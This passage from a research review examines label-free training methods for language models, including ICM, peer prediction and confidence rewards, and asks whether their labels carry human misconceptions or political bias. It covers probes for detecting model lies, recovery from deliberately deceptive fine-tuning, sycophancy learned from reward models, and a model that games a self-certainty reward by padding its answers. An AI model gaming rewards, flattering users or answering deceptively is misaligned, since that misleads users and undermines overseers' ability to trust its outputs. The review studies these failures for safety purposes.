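A model fine-tuned on labels like these will learn whatever pattern the labels follow. The experiments suggest four kinds of systematic error that training could pass on, some better supported than others.

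| Error | How it could enter the labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Widely repeated falsehoods | If most text repeats a false belief, labels that agree with it are easy to predict | Indirect: models that beat students on exam questions still tended to choose the students' most common wrong answers |
| A speaker's view | The model labels a claim by whether someone in the prompt agrees with it | Direct, for CCS, PCA and prompting methods: Alice and the professor |
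| Political and social associations | The model labels a claim by which side or group it goes with | Direct, for the same methods: LIAR, Civil Comments and the liberal answers |
| False confidence | The model gives a firm verdict where no factual answer exists | Direct, for the same methods: political claims mixed with maths |

ICM seems especially vulnerable to the last of these. Each label must be "True" or "False", so an uncertain question looks the same in the training data as a certain one.

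Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a search for coherence could settle on a false but consistent set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that the pretrained model already makes most such sets unlikely, because they contradict what it learned from its training text. This answer is convincing for conspiracy theories, which most text rejects, but it doesn't help with mistakes that most text repeats.

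They also argue that ideologies that look wrong in hindsight, such as the moral defence of slavery, almost always proved incoherent with new observations. ICM gets no new observations while it labels a dataset, so it would need a base model trained on newer text.

A human rights test by Alizadeh and colleagues provides some evidence against the worry about social associations. ICM reduced errors by more than 60% for groups defined by appearance, continent of origin, race or social class. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. This may be because people disagree more openly about these groups, so the training text contains more conflicting patterns.

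That test and the LIAR test measure different things, however. A model can give nearly all the expected answers on human rights by treating every group alike, but no such rule determines whether political statements are accurate, so the model has to judge each one separately.

### Why the errors don't average out

Random mistakes by annotators tend to cancel out over many examples. Suppose a model's estimate of some quantity is the average of $n$ labels, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is

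$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging 1,000 labels reduces the variance to a thousandth of the original. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the variance never falls below 30% of the original, however many labels the developer averages.

ICM's labels all come from one model, so if that model associates a political side with truth, the association can affect thousands of labels in the same direction. Human annotators also share some errors, but their errors vary more because they differ in background, attention and mood. ICM's search also favours errors that follow a pattern over random ones, because they are easier to predict.

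Rerunning the search from different starting points wouldn't necessarily help. It removes errors from an unlucky start, but every run uses the same base model and the same associations.

### Why the errors can stay hidden

Researchers can check labels against reference answers on a benchmark, but label-free training is mainly useful where no such answers exist. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using these methods to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. There, a method that doesn't work might go undetected until it "fails catastrophically".

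The coherence score wouldn't reveal these errors, since a consistent bias can score very well. Human checks would catch some of them, such as a model always agreeing with a professor about easy sums, but would be much less useful for widely repeated falsehoods, because the checkers may believe them too.

A developer without reference answers can still run some tests, such as changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the labels change. If the professor first supports one solution and then the other, and the label follows the professor both times, at least one of the labels is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as checks of this kind. But someone has to think of the distracting feature first, and the most worrying features are the ones people can't see.

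### What a reward model could do with them

A reward model could spread these errors. In the first version of Anthropic's reward-model experiment, ICM labelled a small set of the data and a model trained on that set labelled nearly all the rest, so a bias in the small set would probably have carried over.

Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If a small bias in the labels leads the reward model to give slightly higher scores to responses that agree with the user, the chatbot can learn to agree with users about everything, which researchers call sycophancy.

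In the forum thread on Wen and colleagues' work, one commenter was particularly worried that the chatbot might learn to exploit high scores that an overconfident reward model had little basis for giving. Another participant thought this was unlikely to matter much, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which response scores higher. In this participant's view, the serious mistake is preferring very bad responses to very good ones.

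This is right when confidence is uniformly too high. In the test with political claims, though, bootstrapping marked liberal opinions as correct when they should have received scores similar to those of opposing opinions. A reward model trained on those labels would rank liberal opinions above opposing ones, and reinforcement learning could teach a chatbot to present them as facts. Canavan and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so this is a prediction.

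Only one experiment has taken ICM's moral labels as far as training an assistant. Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank judgments, trained a reward model on them, and had it label the rest of about 199,000. The final reward model was right 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to one trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against the assistant trained with human supervision. These results are encouraging, but the win rate depends on what the judge rewards, and accuracy on Norm Bank measures agreement with a crowd's judgments.

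### When a model knows what people want to hear

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2026 stress tests, said he would be optimistic about ICM only if it held up when a model "knows very well what the humans want to hear" and believes something different.

The professor test is a mild version of this. The professor's answer stands in for what someone in the conversation would like to hear, and the model could often have worked out the right answer itself. Most methods performed noticeably worse. The test is mild because an eight-billion-parameter model may not have been sure of its arithmetic, so in many cases it may have had no firm belief for the professor to contradict.

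A stronger test would take questions that the model answers correctly and confidently when nobody else's opinion is present, then add a strong reason to expect people to prefer the wrong answer. If ICM still found the right labels, Roger's condition would be much closer to being met.

### Do a few trusted labels fix the problem?

If a label-free method can't identify which pattern people want, the obvious remedy is to give it some correct answers, perhaps to easy questions that people can judge reliably. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such labels are enough to recover a model's knowledge when its answers are wrong.

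"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 models, made by fine-tuning eight base models on each of twelve tasks. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 45 + 23 = 78. These models resemble the human simulator in one important way, because they have the information to answer correctly but reproduce someone else's systematic error.

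They then trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, whose answers people could check, and tested the probes on Bob's hard ones. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's each probe recovered. The best probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for Alice's.

| Method | Training data | Share of the gap recovered |
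|---|---|---|
| Best probe with correct labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on pairs of opposite statements | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, without labels | 15% |
| PCA on pairs of opposite statements | All questions, without labels | 36% |

The last two rows matter most for label-free training, whose main advantage is supposed to be that it can use all the data. Here the extra data made both methods much worse. They did reasonably well without labels when trained only on the easy questions. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods gained nothing directly from not needing labels.

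They also detected that something was wrong without any examples of Bob's mistakes, by recording how the probes behave on Alice's easy questions and flagging prompts on which the probes behaved differently. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, so it might help catch errors that would otherwise stay hidden.

The quirky models are probably easier to investigate than a real human simulator would be. Bob's name appears in every prompt where the model gives his kind of answer, but nothing in the prompt marks when a model is repeating a common misconception. The fine-tuning that taught the models Bob's mistakes also taught them Alice's correct answers, so the knowledge was recent and clearly present. Some results also depended on the prompt format. With varied wording, CCS on one model recovered none of the gap, even when trained on easy questions.

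Canavan and colleagues' results are less encouraging about easy labels. Their easy-to-hard probe, trained on number comparisons, did well at spotting malicious commands with the larger model, but on LIAR it followed political leaning. Number comparisons have nothing to do with politics, so the easy labels could not train the probe to ignore political leaning.

Later work by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) supports this explanation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, they asked models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who believes the sun goes round the Earth. They then put true and false answers after the same character description and tested whether eight earlier probes could identify the true ones. All the probes had been built with some form of supervision, and several did worse than chance.

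To find out why, they built questions on which truth conflicted with some other pattern. In one set, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, but the only correct answer used round ones. Nearly all the earlier probes ranked a wrong answer in square brackets above the correct one. Chat training teaches models both to be truthful and to follow instructions, and the probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions.

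The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions where obeying the system's instructions meant giving the wrong answer. As expected from its design, the new probe ranked the answers without error on the three sets of conflicting questions. On the characters' answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe.

A few trusted labels can help a great deal if they include cases where the truth conflicts with the likely distraction, but someone has to anticipate that distraction. Von Klinski and colleagues found that one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three sets of conflicting questions with a newer model, Google's Gemma 4, yet scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers. The probe must have been following another pattern that the researchers hadn't identified.

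The choice of questions to label matters for ICM too. Mahbub and colleagues got their large gain for Nigeria by supplying real answers where ICM was least confident, which works when the model lacks information. But the model is likely to be most confident about widely repeated falsehoods, so the same procedure would tend to miss them. To catch shared misconceptions, a developer would do better to check some of the confident labels with experts or experiments.

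Model activations may contain the information needed to separate truth from popular belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines how models represent falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. The direction in the activations that picks out these beliefs is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates true statements from false ones, so a model can apparently represent "people once believed this" separately from "this is true". However, the finding concerns old mistakes that the training text has since corrected, and the researchers caution that their truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

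Von Klinski and colleagues' test has a similar limit. They discarded every question that the model got wrong when answering as an ordinary assistant. This was sensible, because they wanted to test whether probes could recover something the model clearly knew. But it also removed any question on which the assistant repeats a popular mistake, which is where a human simulator and a truthful model would disagree.

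## Do other objectives without human labels support the same conclusion?

ICM rewards labels that a model can predict from one another. Researchers have also trained language models without human labels by rewarding answers that help predict another model's answers, or by rewarding a model's confidence in what it writes. If models trained this way were right where people are usually wrong, the case against human simulation would be stronger.

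### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from mechanism design, the study of rules under which people do best by being honest. It was originally a way to get honest answers from a crowd when nobody could check them. An honest, informative answer reflects something about the world, so it should help predict what other informed people will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this idea to language models.

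Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, tries to predict one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement in the prediction:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

Here $A_s$ is the answer being scored (the source) and $A_t$ is the answer being predicted (the target). Every participant takes both roles in turn, and the total score is the sum over all pairs and experts. In one example about the law of evidence, reading a participant's answer lowered the expert's log-probability for another answer from −309.0 to −325.4, for a score of −16.4. The log-probabilities are large in magnitude because they add up over every word of a long answer.

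A puzzle from Qiu, Carroll and Allen's conference slides is a simpler example. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many full turns does it make? The correct answer is 4, because travelling around a circle adds a turn, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The question appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the person who set it got it wrong.

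Suppose two participants, Ann and Ben, answer the puzzle. The expert thinks there is a 50% chance that both will answer 3, a 30% chance that both will answer 4, and a 10% chance of each mixed result. Ann's possible scores, using natural logarithms, are:

| Ann's answer | Ben's answer | Probability of Ben's answer before reading Ann's | Probability after reading Ann's | Ann's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
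| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.88 |

If Ann believes the answer is 4 and shares the expert's probabilities, she expects Ben to agree with her 75% of the time. Answering 4 earns her about 0.25 on average, and answering 3 loses her about 0.6, so she does better by being honest.

Subtracting the first prediction also fixes a weakness in ICM's mutual predictability, which can be high when every example gets the same label. If everyone always gives the same answer, the expert is certain of it before reading anything, so labelling everything true would score $\ln(1/1) = 0$.

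### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove a general version of this result, extending earlier work on three participants. They assume that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for how everyone's beliefs are related. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff.

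The proof has two steps. First, the expected loss from lying is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it is never negative. Second, the expected payoff from honesty is proportional to the mutual information between participants' beliefs, which is how much knowing one participant's beliefs reveals about another's. Distorting an answer can't increase this information.

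The theorem allows ties. If everyone swapped 3 and 4, their answers would carry just as much information about one another, and an expert that knew about the swap would predict them equally well. An expert that reads answers in ordinary English probably favours their ordinary meaning, much as the word "harmless" helped ICM choose between two opposite labellings.

Real models learn from different data, so they don't share a prior. A second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as they come from the same population and the differences are bounded. The differences are bounded if, for example, everyone gives each option in a multiple-choice question at least a 1% chance. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be close to the best strategy. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen et al.) proves a related result for models that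 interact repeatedly, and reports significant gains in factual accuracy without labels or fine-tuning.

In these theorems, honesty means reporting one's own belief. If Ann believes that the small circle turns three times, she scores about 0.1 on average for answering 3 and about −0.6 for answering 4. The method therefore rewards her for reporting her belief even when it is wrong. A model that had learned a popular misconception from its training text would also do best by repeating it.

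The slides raise another problem that bears directly on human simulation. A participant gains nothing by reporting information that it knows won't help predict anyone else's answer. Suppose that in the vault example, one model could tell that a thief had hacked the camera, but every other model believed the footage. Reporting the hack wouldn't raise that model's score, and would lower it if the report led the expert to expect that the others had noticed too. Using a large and varied group makes it harder for a model to be sure that nobody else knows, but the slides describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

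### Recovering from deceptive training

Qiu, Carroll and Allen also tested the method in training. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then tried to reverse the damage. The expert was a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. For each question, they paired answers with high and low peer prediction scores and trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering subjects such as maths, law and medicine, and they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

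| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy after 6,400 recovery steps | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.80% | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 50.80% | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 50.80% | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

The paper describes this as recovering most of the loss, which is a little generous, since the model regained between half and three-fifths of it. The result is still striking for such a small expert. Training on the direct judgments of a seven-billion-parameter model did worse.

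In this experiment, as in ICM's successes, the model could already answer many of the questions. It had learned to give false answers instead, and the training brought back some of the true ones. Nothing in the results suggests that it learned to reject a mistake it had believed.

### Small experts and large participants

People usually evaluate a model without human labels by asking another model to grade its answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen compared these model judges with peer prediction by testing how well each method's scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including at gaps of more than 100 times.

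For instance, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest version of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions, compared with 54.1% for participants of its own size. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, because the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 74.1% as an expert on participants of its own size.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain the trend by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

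Detecting deliberate lies is different from detecting mistakes. In another test, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for the model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
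| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome tends to produce low values. But with the largest expert, peer prediction gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers. Average scores and average accuracy were strongly correlated in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), uncorrelated in the humanities (0.02), and negatively correlated in general knowledge (−0.56). We might expect popular misconceptions in general knowledge, but one figure for one subject is weak evidence.

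The number of participants who are wrong also matters. In a group of four, an expert with seven billion parameters penalised deceptive answers when one participant was deceptive, but rewarded them when two or three were. A much smaller expert generally still favoured honesty when two or three were deceptive. A popular misconception would also make most participants wrong, though they would be sincere.

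Like ICM, peer prediction relies on the idea that good answers help predict one another, but it compares answers from different models, while ICM uses one model's predictions. Using several models should help if they have independent information, but less if they learned the same mistakes from similar text. Qiu, Carroll and Allen compared the method with model judges but not with human labels. Their results are encouraging for catching a model that lies, but they don't show that an honest model's beliefs differ from those of the people whose writing it learned from.

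### Confidence as a reward

A simpler approach rewards a model for giving confident answers. This assumes that a fairly capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, measured confidence with a quantity called self-certainty. As a model writes, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the $n$ words (strictly, tokens) of the answer:

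$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

$U$ gives every word the same probability, and $p_i$ is the model's distribution at step $i$. With a vocabulary of four words, a model that gives one word a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each scores 2.08 for that step. A model that gives one word 0.4 and the others 0.2 each scores 0.05. The score doesn't depend on whether the favoured word is right.

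Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on 7,500 maths problems.

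| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting what code does) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on self-certainty gave about three-quarters of the improvement that training on correct answers gave on the two maths benchmarks, and did better on both code benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also report gains for Llama and OLMo models.

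When a fixed copy of the base model calculated the reward, the model in training learned to exploit it after about 100 updates by adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Calculating the reward with the current version of the model prevented the exploit.

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy instead. Entropy is high when many next words are about equally likely and low when one dominates. Without labels, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO with correct answers. On two code benchmarks, its average rose from 22.3% to 27.0% without labels, compared with 25.4% for GRPO.

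However, the training did use some outside information. Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop each reinforcement learning run by checking the model's performance on a validation set. A developer without correct answers might not know when to stop, as in the attempt to reproduce ICM on Alpaca.

Confidence rewards and ICM both train a model towards answers that it already finds probable, but ICM scores whole sets of labels, while confidence rewards score one answer at a time. Both papers compared their methods only with correct answers, not with labels from fallible annotators. The gains are mostly in maths and code, where a simulator of a careful person would also do well. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement on questions about individual people's values. They also found smaller gains in maths with Llama, which they think may be because Llama is less capable at maths.

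### What happens to a confident mistake

In 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, examined why such rewards work and when they stop working. They argue that all rewards based on a model's own signals sharpen its existing preferences. Their clearest case rewards the model for giving whichever answer it gives most often. If that answer has probability $p$, the most that one update can raise it to is

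$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training resists change. Suppose a model answers 3 to the rolling-circle puzzle 60% of the time and 4 the rest of the time. With $\beta = 1$, three such updates raise the probability of the wrong answer to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If the model had started at 60% for the right answer, the numbers would be the same.

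He and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a low-entropy reward. For only three problems, training changed whether the model's main answer was right. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its existing main answer, whether right or wrong.

In longer runs that used thousands of problems and rewarded the most common answer, accuracy at first kept up with the accuracy from training on correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the settings only delayed the drop, to about 1,000 steps at best. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable.

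Strengthening a wrong answer to one problem could still improve performance on others, so an improvement on a benchmark doesn't show that the reward favoured correct answers during training. On a popular misconception, the typical human answer is probably also the model's most common answer, so this kind of training would make the model more like a human simulator.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, rewarding answers at random regardless of whether they were correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points.

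| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Agarwal and colleagues used the same model for their maths experiments. Their entropy reward raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 27 points, but without a random-reward run in the same setup, we can't tell how much of that gain came from rewarding confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards made performance collapse in their own setup, so their gains are harder to explain as an effect that random rewards would also produce.

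Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the model solves problems. It often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, though it can't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, this change would have raised overall accuracy by only about eight percentage points, so other things must have improved too.

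Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO itself favours behaviours the model already has. GRPO limits how far one update can change a probability, and this limit can strengthen common behaviours even when the rewards are random. But random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues write that the large gains on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

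Others think the model had seen the benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen but not on Llama. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing how the training activates memorised answers inside the model. Shao and colleagues found that, on a 2025 competition held after the models' training data ended, flawed rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points and correct rewards did clearly better.

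Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that contamination can't be the whole explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved copies of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. One was from the end of general pretraining, and the other was from shortly after the developers switched to a mixture with more task-focused text. They trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

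The later copy improved more. When that copy supplied the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier copy gained 2.9. The best of the later copy's 16 runs went from 13.5% to 57%, but identifying that run required correct answers, so the average better indicates what a developer without labels could expect.

Another test replaced the maths questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither the random tokens nor the random rewards could have taught the model arithmetic, so it must already have had some ability that it wasn't using reliably.

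Random rewards and ICM are very different objectives, yet both can bring out abilities that a model acquired earlier. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly found that a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt improved a base model's accuracy. Some improvement after label-free training is therefore weak evidence that its objective favours truth. An advantage over random rewards or labels on the same model would be stronger evidence. To count against human simulation, that advantage would have to appear on questions people usually get wrong. None of these experiments included that comparison.
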